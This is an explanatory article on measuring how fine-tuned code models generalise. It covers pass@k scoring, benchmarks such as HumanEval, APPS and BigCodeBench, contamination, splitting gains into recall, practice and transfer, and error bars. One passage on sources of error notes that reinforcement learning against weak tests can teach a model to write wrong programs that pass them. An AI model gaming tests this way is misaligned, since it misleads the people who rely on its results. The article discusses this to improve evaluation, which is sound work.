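# Measuring generalisation in fine-tuned code models with in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets

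## Code models, fine-tuning and the two kinds of test set

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a description in words. Developers often fine-tune a general code model, which means training it further on one kind of problem. Competitive programming is a popular choice because contest websites offer thousands of problems with clear statements, solutions and automatic marking. A model fine-tuned on these problems usually scores higher on contest problems than it did before.

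To find out whether fine-tuning has made a model a better programmer in general, evaluators run it on two test sets. The in-distribution set holds problems of the same kind, and from the same sources, as the fine-tuning data. The out-of-distribution set holds problems of a different kind, in this case utility tasks, which are short practical jobs such as parsing a file or reshaping a table. Evaluators then compare the model's gains on the two sets.

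### How a code model learns

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model works through a huge body of text and code, learning to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The objective is to maximise the likelihood of the next token (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025, *Artificial or Just Artful?*). DeepMind pretrained AlphaCode, a system for solving programming contest problems, on 715 gigabytes of code from public GitHub repositories (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Models pretrained this way write fluent code, but Li and colleagues found that without further training they could solve very few contest problems.

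Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with the same sort of prediction, on a much smaller set of worked examples. Each example pairs a problem statement $x$ with a reference solution $y$, and training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to every token of the solution in turn. The sum runs over the solution only. The model sees the statement but earns nothing for predicting it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this recipe at OpenAI to turn their code model Codex into a second one, Codex-S. They collected 10,000 problems from contest and interview-preparation websites, and added problems built from about 40,000 functions that they had traced in running open-source projects.

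Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a problem's statement and some tests, whereas SFT needs a solution, so having trained on a problem means something different under each method. In RL, the model writes its own attempts, a checker runs them against the tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained on contest problems with a binary reward, where an attempt earned full reward if it succeeded and none otherwise. Their main algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and rates each one against the group's average, so a problem provides no training signal if every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

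### A contest problem and a utility task

Li and colleagues reprint "Backspace", a problem from the contest site Codeforces, which rates it as medium in difficulty. The program must decide whether someone typing a string *s* one letter at a time can end up with a string *t* if they may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter not yet deleted, or does nothing if there is none. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The problem statement specifies the exact format of the input (the number of cases, then two lines for each case) and the output (YES or NO for each case). One file may hold 100,000 cases, with up to 200,000 letters in total, and the program has two seconds to run.

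Trying every combination of keypresses would take far too long at that size. The solution instead works backwards from the ends of *s* and *t*. If the last letters match, it removes both. If they don't, the last letter of *s* must be replaced with a Backspace, which also deletes the letter before it, so the solution removes two letters from *s* and continues. The code needs only a few lines and no libraries, and nearly all of the difficulty is in finding the method. The solver gets a few example cases to try, and the site marks the submission on hidden tests.

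The utility task comes from BigCodeBench and appears in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026). The model must write a function, `task_func`, that takes a list of numbers, shuffles each of its permutations, adds up the absolute differences between neighbours in each, and returns the average of those sums. The prompt supplies the opening lines, which import `itertools` and `shuffle` from Python's standard library. The description already spells out the algorithm, so the model only needs to know the library calls and follow the instructions closely, even where they are slightly inconsistent. The description gives the default list as the numbers from 1 to 10, while the supplied code gives 1 and 2.

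A contest problem based on the same sum would use a longer list. Ten numbers have only 3.6 million permutations, which a program can enumerate. With a longer list, the solver would have to notice that the average over all orderings is the mean difference between two of the numbers, multiplied by one less than the length of the list.

| | Contest problem | Utility task |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A story with the real problem inside it | A literal account of the job |
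| Interface | Usually reads text input and prints text output | A named function that returns a value or acts on files, tables or plots |
| Main difficulty | Finding an algorithm | Choosing and combining library calls, following details |
| Libraries | Seldom necessary | Central to the task |
| Speed | Strict limits on time and memory | Usually secondary |

These are tendencies, and some contest sites also use function calls. The permutation task is a mild example of its kind because it uses only the standard library. In the breakdown Klassert reproduces, 63% of BigCodeBench tasks use at least one computation library, such as pandas or NumPy, and 30% use at least one library for system work, such as handling files.

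### Scoring with pass@1 and pass@k

For both kinds of problem, evaluators run the model's program on the tests and count it as correct only if it passes all of them. Language models normally pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct program one time and an incorrect one the next. The usual score, pass@1, is the probability that one sampled program is correct, averaged over the problems. If the model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate is $c/n$. Some evaluators turn the randomness off and generate one program per problem.

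The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ programs is correct. Chen and colleagues gave the standard estimator, again averaged over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible batches of $k$ programs, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct one. If a model writes ten programs for a problem and three are correct, pass@1 is 0.3. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them use only the seven wrong ones, so the pass@5 estimate is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the pass@1 estimate, gives results that are too low on average. In this example it gives 0.83.

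The choice of $k$ matters a good deal. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1 on its makers' own benchmark and 72.3% at pass@100. And pass@1 on its own conceals something. A model that solves every problem three times in ten has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does a model that always solves three problems out of ten and never the others. At pass@5 the first would score about 83% and the second still 30%. (The formula $1-(1-p)^5$ is exact here, because 0.3 is the model's true rate of success and not an estimate from a few samples.)

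### The benchmarks that recur

Those Codex figures come from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems scored by pass@k. Each problem has a function header, a short description and, on average, 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems by hand because their training data covered a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is a Google Research set of 974 small Python tasks, written by crowd workers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021). Most tasks are one sentence long, and each has three tests, all of which appear in the prompt. One of the paper's measures counts a task as solved if any of 80 samples passes, which is closer to pass@80 than to pass@1, and the paper's headline figures are not comparable with later pass@1 scores.

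*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and other open sites. The problems are split evenly between training and testing, and have three difficulty levels, from introductory to competition. The paper reports "strict accuracy", the share of problems on which the program passes every test, which equals pass@1 when there is one program per problem. It also reports the average share of tests passed, a much more lenient measure.

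Li and colleagues built CodeContests to fine-tune and test AlphaCode, with 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. They allowed ten submissions per test problem, chosen from a larger pool of samples. Because weak tests might accept wrong programs, they also checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems per dataset. About 60% of the accepted programs were wrong on APPS, 30% on HumanEval, and 4% on CodeContests after they had added generated tests and dropped poorly tested problems. They drew many samples per problem (200 for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests), which gives wrong programs many more chances to pass than pass@1 does.

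*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects newer contest problems. It started with 612 from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and has grown since. Jain, Han and colleagues compute pass@1 from ten samples per problem. Each problem is labelled with its release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its cutoff date, when its training data ends.

BigCodeBench, by Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues, is the main collection of utility tasks. Its 1,140 tasks involve 723 different function calls from 139 Python libraries (*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, 2025), and a task uses 2.8 libraries on average (*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, 2026). Scores are again pass@1, with an average of 5.6 tests per task. A subset contains 148 hard tasks. Each task has two wordings, a long one with examples ("Complete") and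 a short one closer to how people ask for things ("Instruct"). Klassert notes that models score 8.5% lower on average with the short wording, so a BigCodeBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which wording was used.

### In-distribution relative to what

Whether a benchmark is in-distribution or out-of-distribution depends on the training set it is compared with. LiveCodeBench is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on Codeforces problems. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to repair reported faults in large existing codebases, and used LiveCodeBench as the out-of-distribution test of distant transfer.

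A benchmark's relation to the training data can also change when only the training data changes. Chen and colleagues suspected that Codex's HumanEval score was lower than it could have been because ordinary GitHub code, which is full of classes, scripts and configuration files, looks so little like a standalone function written from a description. So they put their SFT problems into HumanEval's format, which brought the training data much closer to the benchmark.

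For fine-tuned code models, "out-of-distribution" nearly always means relative to the fine-tuning data, so the pretraining data may still have included similar tasks. For example, a task about reading a CSV file is out-of-distribution relative to a fine-tuning set of contest problems, but the pretraining data probably included thousands of scripts that read CSV files.

### Held-out is not the same as out-of-distribution

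A held-out problem is one that the developers deliberately kept out of training, while an out-of-distribution problem differs in kind from the training problems. People often confuse the two terms, but a problem can be either one without being the other.

The most common kind of test set is held-out but in-distribution, as in MBPP. Austin and colleagues fine-tuned on 374 of its tasks and tested on 500 others, which the same crowd workers wrote to the same instructions, so they are as in-distribution as test problems can be. The CodeContests test set is also in-distribution. Li and colleagues split CodeContests by date, so that every training problem appeared online before any test problem. This protects well against leakage, but the test problems are still Codeforces problems. Zhang and colleagues go further and test on recent contest problems that have no deliberate connection to their training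 problems and seldom call for the same techniques. They correctly call this an "in-domain" baseline.

A test set can also differ in kind from most of the training data without being held out. BigCodeBench, for example, is public, reference solutions included, so its tasks can end up in the training data of a model fine-tuned mostly on contest problems. A high score on those tasks would then be poor evidence of transfer.

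*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the first of these properties to distinguish contamination from normal training. It treats fine-tuning on a benchmark's training split as normal practice and fine-tuning on the test split as cheating. Contamination, or leakage, in this sense means that the training data contains test problems or equivalents of them. Training on many similar problems doesn't count as contamination.

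### What a higher score can mean

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data included some of the test problems, or close equivalents, and the model is recalling them.

Or it may have had a lot of practice at one kind of problem without having met any of the test items. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with school mathematics: a model that has seen three questions of a certain type may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can do the next by something like "muscle memory". (It counts such practice as a form of contamination, a wider use of the word than the one above.)

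The third possibility, which developers hope for, is that the model has gained a wider skill that would also show on work unlike the training problems. Any real gain may be a mixture of these possibilities. Shibaev and colleagues discuss a similar list for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. They add that a model may simply have adapted to the benchmark's format and workflow, and they find no standard way to tell which explanation holds.

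With one sample per problem, the largest Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval and Codex-S solved 37.7%. Recall, practice with the format, or better programming ability could each explain this rise of about nine points. HumanEval's problems were new and hand-written, which makes recall less likely, but Chen and colleagues compare some of them to simple interview questions, and some of the SFT data came from interview-preparation sites, so it may well have included close equivalents. The SFT problems also had HumanEval's format, so the model had practised that kind of exercise. Training on tens of thousands of correct functions might also have made the model better at programming.

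## How the comparison is computed and what each result means

Codex-S gained nine points on HumanEval, but that benchmark alone could not show what the gain consisted of. A second test set narrows the possibilities, though by less than evaluators often assume.

### Gains and headroom

The gain on a test set is the model's pass@1 after fine-tuning minus its pass@1 before:

$$G = r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}$$

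Gains are hard to compare when the starting scores differ. A model that already solves 90% of a set can gain ten points at most. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a normalised gain, which divides the gain by the headroom (the share of the set that the model failed before training):

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{G}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For Codex-S this is 8.9 points out of a possible 71.2, or 12.5%.

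The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 40% on contest problems and from 80% to 90% on utility tasks. The contest gain is twice as large in percentage points, but half as large as a share of the possible remaining improvement (25% against 50%). On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$ for a score $r$, the two gains are nearly equal (0.98 and 0.81). The scores alone don't determine which scale is right. It's better to avoid the problem by picking utility tasks on which the base model scores about as well as on the contest problems. If that isn't possible, evaluators should at least report the starting scores.

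Dividing by headroom works poorly for losses. A fall from 90% to 80% comes out as −100% and a fall from 20% to 10% as −12.5%, although the first removes only a ninth of the model's successes and the second removes half. For losses it makes more sense to divide by the score before training, since a model can lose only the successes it already had. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) sets its upper limit on forgetting in this way.

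The headroom may also be smaller than it looks. Jain and colleagues point out that about a quarter of CodeContests problems have several correct outputs for the same input, so a checker that accepts only one output will reject some correct programs.

To compare the two test sets, evaluators subtract the out-of-distribution gain from the in-distribution gain, $G_{\text{in}} - G_{\text{out}}$. They tend to read a large difference as narrow learning and a small one as general learning.

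### Why two sets are not enough

Contest test problems resemble the fine-tuning data more closely than utility tasks do, and some of them may be in it. Either fact could explain a larger gain on contest problems, so the difference in gains doesn't separate recall of particular problems from practice at that kind of problem. Bigger test sets would measure the difference more precisely but still wouldn't separate the two.

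What does help is a third group: contest problems that have no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. Seen and unseen contest problems are the same kind of problem and differ in exposure. Unseen contest problems and utility tasks are both new to the model and differ in kind. If $s$ is the share of the in-distribution set that is seen, its gain splits up exactly:

$$G_{\text{in}} = s\,(G_{\text{seen}} - G_{\text{unseen}}) + (G_{\text{unseen}} - G_{\text{out}}) + G_{\text{out}}$$

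The bracket multiplied by $s$ is the item-specific gain, the next bracket is the distribution-specific gain, and $G_{\text{out}}$ is the transfer gain.

Here is an invented example, in which half of the contest problems are seen.

| Group (invented figures) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen contest problems | 30% | 58% | 28 points |
| Unseen contest problems | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
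| All contest problems | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Utility tasks | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

Seen problems, which make up half of the set, improved by 20 points more than unseen ones, so this item-specific gain contributes 10 of the 18 points. The distribution-specific gain is 8 − 3 = 5 points, and the remaining 3 points are transfer.

An evaluator with only two sets would see gains of 18 and 3 points. They would see the same gains if the score on seen problems had risen to 51% and the score on unseen ones to 45%. The contest gain would then consist of 3 item-specific points, 12 distribution-specific points and 3 points of transfer. Unlike the model in the table, which mostly recalls old problems, that model would have become much better at new contest problems.

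The split also depends on the test set. If the model in the table had seen only a tenth of the contest problems, it would have gained 10 points on them (2 item-specific, 5 distribution-specific and 3 transfer) instead of 18. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report very different in-distribution gains for the same model if their test sets were contaminated to different degrees.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on MBPP, with HumanEval as the out-of-distribution control.

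### What the division assumes

All groups in the example start at 30%, so they have equal room to improve, which is rare with real groups. Seen problems are often older ones with many solutions online, and the base model may already solve some of them because those solutions were in its pretraining data. Scores on seen problems then have less room to rise, which makes the measured item-specific gain too small.

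The groups should also be of comparable difficulty, because a model can improve more easily on problems it almost solves than on problems far beyond it. Equal starting scores don't guarantee this, because pass@1 doesn't show how the successes are spread over the problems. If the evaluators control the training, they can satisfy both assumptions by randomly choosing which contest problems go into the training data. They can't do this for the utility tasks, so they can only match those tasks to the contest problems as closely as possible.

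Leakage into the groups that are supposed to be clean also distorts the results. Suppose a fifth of the "unseen" contest problems in the example have undetected semantic duplicates in the training data, and that these problems gain 28 points like the seen ones. The average gain of the unseen group then rises from 8 to 12 points, so the difference between seen and unseen problems shrinks from 20 to 16 and the distribution-specific gain grows from 5 to 9. The undetected leakage makes recall look like skill at contest problems. Leakage into the utility tasks is worse, because recall then looks like transfer.

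Even when all of this holds, the division relies on an untested assumption that general improvement adds the same 3 points on contest problems as on utility tasks. Better general programming ability might add 6 points on contest problems and only 3 on utility tasks, and the formula would then wrongly count 3 of those 6 points as distribution-specific.

### Patterns and their rival explanations

| Result | Obvious reading | Rival explanations |
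|---|---|---|
| All three groups rise | The model programs better in general | It learned an answer format that suits every set; utility tasks leaked into training; the "before" scores were too low |
| Only seen contest problems rise | Recall | The unseen problems were too hard to show an improvement |
| Seen and unseen contest problems rise, utility tasks stay flat | A skill specific to contests | Undetected duplicates among the unseen problems; a learned contest format; real transfer offset by forgetting; too few utility tasks, or too little headroom |
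| Contest problems rise, utility tasks fall | Forgetting | The contest format carried over to tasks that need another one; longer answers that hit a length limit; chance |

Answer format appears in three of the four rows because it can raise or lower a score. A base model may surround a correct program with so much commentary that the scoring script fails to find it. Fine-tuning on contest problems teaches the model to give its code without the commentary, which raises scores on every set. But it may also teach the model to write programs that read text input and print a result. If the model does this when a utility task requires a function named `task_func`, it fails every test, even if it can use pandas well.

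The best measurement of this effect comes from mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested models trained with RL on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, on the harder MATH-500. Strict accuracy, which requires the answer to appear in the expected format, rose by 13 points, while lenient accuracy rose by only 3. An evaluator who had only the strict score would have credited the models with more than four times as much transfer. Evaluators can run the same check on code by rescoring the saved outputs from before and after training with a more forgiving script, which extracts the program wherever it appears and adapts its interface.

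Format probably matters less for a code model that already answers in the right format. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder for format alone, and the model's scores on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP fell slightly. But the model scored 88% on HumanEval before this training, so the scoring script must already have been able to parse most of its answers.

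An average can hide forgetting. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) compared RL-trained models with their base models prompt by prompt, across three models and three sets of coding problems. Ordinary RL for correctness raised pass@1 on 45.5% of the prompts and lowered it on 13.5%. The average change, a gain of 9.5 points, does not show these losses. An unchanged utility score could likewise hide a fair amount of learning and an equal amount of forgetting.

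It therefore helps to count the tasks that the model newly solves and newly fails, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* does. These counts need a correction for chance. That paper uses multiple-choice questions and subtracts the changes that lucky guesses would produce. Guessing is rarely a problem with code, but random sampling is. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task both before and after training, comparing one program from each stage will show the task as newly solved 21% of the time and as newly failed another 21%. Sampling several programs per task makes the comparison much more reliable.

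Another possibility is that the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. This would raise pass@1 but leave pass@100 about the same. In the experiments of Le Bronnec and colleagues, pass@100 rose by 10.6 points on average, about as much as pass@1, so greater reliability can't fully explain those gains.

### Which errors cancel

Testing the same model on the same problems before and after training removes a good deal of error. A hard problem is hard both times. A task with a broken test that no program can pass adds nothing to the gain, although it dilutes it: if a tenth of the tasks are broken, a ten-point gain on the sound ones shows up as nine. Leakage during pretraining raises both scores and mostly drops out, apart from the headroom it uses up. (It drops out less neatly if fine-tuning makes the model better at retrieving what it had already memorised.)

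Errors that affect the two measurements differently don't cancel, and they are usually in the "before" score. If that score is too low, the measured gain is too high by the same amount. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues tried in 2025 to replicate seven papers that claimed RL had improved models' reasoning. They didn't find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the models before RL than earlier evaluations had.

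This can happen even in a careful evaluation if the starting model has only been pretrained. Such a model continues a text plausibly, which doesn't always mean answering correctly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing such models, describes one that gave a wrong answer and then explained why it was wrong, as a textbook might. A script that extracts only the answer will mark this as a failure of reasoning. To avoid formatting and extraction problems, Jain and colleagues included a worked example in the prompt for pretrained models but not for instruction-tuned ones. That is fairer than using an identical prompt, but it means the prompt changes along with the model.

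Weak tests are another source of error that may not cancel. RL rewards any program that passes, so a model trained against weak tests may learn to write wrong programs that pass them. If the test set's tests are weak in similar ways, more wrong programs will pass after training than before.

Subtracting one gain from the other removes any improvement that raises scores on both sets equally, such as tidier formatting. The transfer gain has no such correction, so in the three-part division a formatting improvement common to all the groups counts entirely as transfer, which is the part developers most want to be real.

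### Sampling error

The utility score in the example rose by 3 points. Suppose there are 400 utility tasks and the model writes one program for each before and after fine-tuning. It newly solves 40 tasks (10%) and newly fails 28 (7%). A slightly different set of tasks, or another run of the same model, could easily have given different numbers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the uncertainty from the difference on each problem, since both models face the same problems. Here the difference is +1 for a newly solved task, −1 for a newly failed one and 0 for the rest. If $b$ is the newly solved share, $c$ the newly failed share and $n$ the number of tasks, the paired standard error works out as

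$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17 - 0.0009}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −1 to +7 points. The 3-point gain is not distinguishable from zero, and neither is it evidence that there was no transfer, because the interval includes a gain of 7 points.

Pairing matters. An evaluator who had only the two scores, 30% and 33%, would have to treat them as independent and combine their standard errors:

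$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

This gives 3.3 points. The paired error is smaller because the two versions of the model mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when a paper doesn't publish results for each task. On many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference is about equal to the standard error of a single score, $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For the utility tasks that gives 2.3 points, close to the exact figure.

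With the same rates of change, using all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points, and a 3-point gain would be just large enough to distinguish from zero. With only the 148 hard tasks, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

Generating more programs per problem also helps. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's random choices as it writes. Averaging over many programs removes most of the prediction noise, which Wang finds is usually the larger of the two when the models being compared are similar. On HumanEval, for a model that scores around 50%, an unpaired comparison with one program per problem can detect differences of about 11 points. Pairing brings this down to 8 points, and pairing with averaging brings it down to between 2 and 4. Each additional program helps less, though.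 When the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that generating four programs per problem instead of one halves the variance of a single model's score, but no number of programs can remove more than two thirds of it.

A modest gain on a small benchmark is less certain than it looks. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, a reward for passing tests raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 0.884 to 0.915. With one program per problem, that is five more problems solved out of 164. Even if the model still solved every problem it had solved before, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in sixteen by chance alone.

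The two gains in a comparison come from different problems, so their errors are independent and combine by the same square-root formula. Suppose the invented example has 200 seen and 200 unseen contest problems. The model newly solves 32% of the seen problems and newly fails 4%, while it newly solves 15% of the unseen problems and newly fails 7%.

| Part of the 18-point gain (invented figures) | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
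|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | 10 | 2.5 | 5 to 15 |
| Distribution-specific | 5 | 3.9 | −3 to 13 |
| Transfer | 3 | 2.1 | −1 to 7 |

Only the item-specific part is clearly above zero. The plain two-set comparison on the same data would give a difference of 15 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is highly significant but doesn't separate recall from skill.

A significant gain on one test set and a non-significant gain on another don't show that the two gains differ, though they are often read that way. Here, the gain on unseen contest problems is significant, at 8 points with an error of 3.3, and the gain on utility tasks is not. The distribution-specific row gives the difference between the two gains, which is 5 points with an error of 3.9 and therefore not significant.

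These formulas treat every problem as an independent draw. But some contest problems come in an easy and a hard version, and a model that solves one is more likely to solve the other. Miller proposes grouping related problems and computing a clustered standard error. On reading-comprehension questions that shared a passage, this made the standard error up to three times as large. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such paired and clustered comparisons.

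### Variation between training runs

A paired standard error describes one fine-tuned model. It does not include how much the results might vary if the model were retrained with another random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no improvement in accuracy, and built five more training corpora to try to fix it. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret, and training variation was about twice the sampling error. The run that scored 68.7 also left out the requested answer line on 41% of the items, against 10% and 3% for the others, so format may explain part of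 its low score.

Published figures for code are smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL runs with three seeds and found standard deviations on LiveCodeBench of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model. *To See is Not to Master* (2026), on teaching models to use private libraries, generated training data and fine-tuned four times, and found standard deviations between 0.33 and 1.49 points. But three or four runs are too few to rule out an occasional bad one, and even two of the three Greek runs agreed to within 0.2 points.

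To compare two training recipes that differ by $\Delta$ points, when runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of runs per recipe as

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A gain over a base model needs half as many, because nobody retrains the base model. For a gain of 3 points this comes to about two runs if $\sigma$ is 1 point, and 23 if it is 4.4. The formula covers only the variation between runs, so sampling error comes on top.

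Each run produces both a contest score and a utility score, so a bad run may lower both. Part of the drop then cancels in the difference between the gains. Evaluators with several runs should therefore compute that difference within each run and look at how much it varies across runs.

### Comparing many models on two benchmarks

Outsiders often have no score from before fine-tuning, because the company has released only the finished model, but they can still compare it with other models. If most models' scores on two benchmarks follow a regular relation, and one model scores far higher on the first benchmark than its score on the second predicts, something has raised its score on the first benchmark in particular.

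Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. The correlation across models was only 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Pretrained models and closed commercial ones scored about the same on both benchmarks. Many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on LiveCodeBench. One DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60 on HumanEval+ and 26 on the LiveCodeBench problems. It beat Command R+, a model almost a hundred times larger, on HumanEval+ but was far behind it on LiveCodeBench.

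Jain and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to HumanEval. Here short functions are the familiar material and contest problems are the distant test, which reverses the usual roles. Either leaked HumanEval problems or fine-tuning data full of short exercises in the same style would produce this pattern. Fine-tuning still helped outside HumanEval, raising three larger open models by 7 to 10 points on LiveCodeBench over their pretrained versions.

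A scatter plot doesn't show how large a gap has to be before it is suspicious. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned the idea into a statistical test. The evaluator picks a benchmark to check, a similar reference benchmark, and a group of reference models, and runs all the models on both. A smooth curve $H$ through the reference models' results then converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original one. The suspicious excess is

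$$\delta = S_{\text{original}} - H(S_{\text{reference}})$$

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Models with that score usually get 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder. This model gets 72% on it, 35 points higher. To get a p-value, the test repeats the calculation many times, randomly resampling both the reference models and the problems each time.

The meaning of an excess depends on the reference benchmark. If the benchmark rewords the original problems, an excess shows that the model depends on the exact wording. If it contains new problems of the same kind, the excess approximates an item-specific gain. If it is a different benchmark for the same task, the excess mixes item-specific and distribution-specific gains, as in the plain two-set design. Dekoninck and colleagues call all three "contamination", which they define by inflated performance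 rather than by the presence of test problems in the training data.

The method was tested on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark problems or rewordings of them. When the reference was a set of new problems of the same kind, the method detected 98% of these models, compared with 71% for the best earlier method, and its estimates of the excess closely matched the true values ($r^2 = 0.94$). None of the four benchmarks involved code.

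The version that uses a different benchmark is much less reliable. It gave Microsoft's small Phi-2 model an excess of 39 points on GSM8K relative to MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was responsible, because a model can reason in writing before it answers on GSM8K but must answer with a single token on MathQA. A comparison of contest problems with utility tasks could have the same problem. The test also measures a model only against reference models, so if all of them have seen the benchmark, the expected score is already inflated and the excess comes out too small.

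Effective robustness is a closely related measure from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on the standard ImageNet test set and on sets of pictures collected in other ways. Models with higher standard accuracy nearly always did better on the new pictures too, so a higher score there was no evidence of special robustness. They therefore fitted a trend $\beta$ to ordinary models and measured each model's distance from it:

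$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the standard set and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted set. ConStat makes the same kind of prediction in the opposite direction, from the new benchmark to the old one.

Taori and colleagues pair this with relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a training method causes. For a fine-tuned code model, relative robustness is the transfer gain. The two measures can have opposite signs. Image models trained to withstand deliberate tampering were 6.7 points above the trend on one set of video frames, but the training had lowered accuracy on that set by 8.5 points on average for one common type of model. They were above the trend only because their standard accuracy had fallen even further.

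Fine-tuned code models can easily show the opposite combination. In the invented example, suppose that ordinary models score about the same on contest problems and utility tasks. A model that scores 48% on contest problems should then score about 48% on utility tasks, but this one scores 33%, so its effective robustness is −15. Its transfer gain is +3, so fine-tuning has made it slightly better at utility tasks, but its contest score has become a much worse guide to its performance on them.

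The trend is harder to establish for code than for images. On the closest of the new image sets, models' standard scores predicted their new scores almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00), while the correlation of 0.72 between HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench corresponds to an $r^2$ of about 0.5. Part of that scatter comes from the fine-tuned models under suspicion, so evaluators must fit the trend to the other models alone and choose those models before looking at the results.

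## Choosing an out-of-distribution set

Utility tasks differ from contest problems in many ways, and any of these differences could explain why a fine-tuned model improves on contest problems but not on BigCodeBench. The model may have learned algorithms that utility tasks never need, or it may only be putting its answers in the wrong form. To find the reason, evaluators have to change one thing at a time.

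| Difference | A way to change it alone |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Rewrite contest problems as functions, keeping the tests |
| Wording | Reword the statement, keeping the problem |
| Algorithms | Use contest problems whose techniques are missing from the fine-tuning data |
| Library knowledge | Add the relevant documentation to the prompt |
| Length | Group problems by the length of the reference solution |
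| Programming language | Ask for the same program in another language |
| Difficulty | Group problems by the base model's pass rate |

Shibaev and colleagues found a steep drop in score between two tasks that were much more alike than contests and utility work. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model to complete half-written methods from Django, a Python web framework. When they asked it to write whole methods from the same codebase, its score fell from 52.9% to 19.8%. Both tasks used the same language and libraries, and the researchers attribute the low scores to overfitting to the output format. If the second set had been BigCodeBench, a similar fall would have looked like a failure to transfer between two kinds of programming.

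Format errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy. They also traced individual answers from seven public models that other developers had fine-tuned to repair software faults. Across three Django tasks, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% before fine-tuning to 43.1% after. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 47.2% had format or parsing errors and the other 52.8% had real mistakes in the code.

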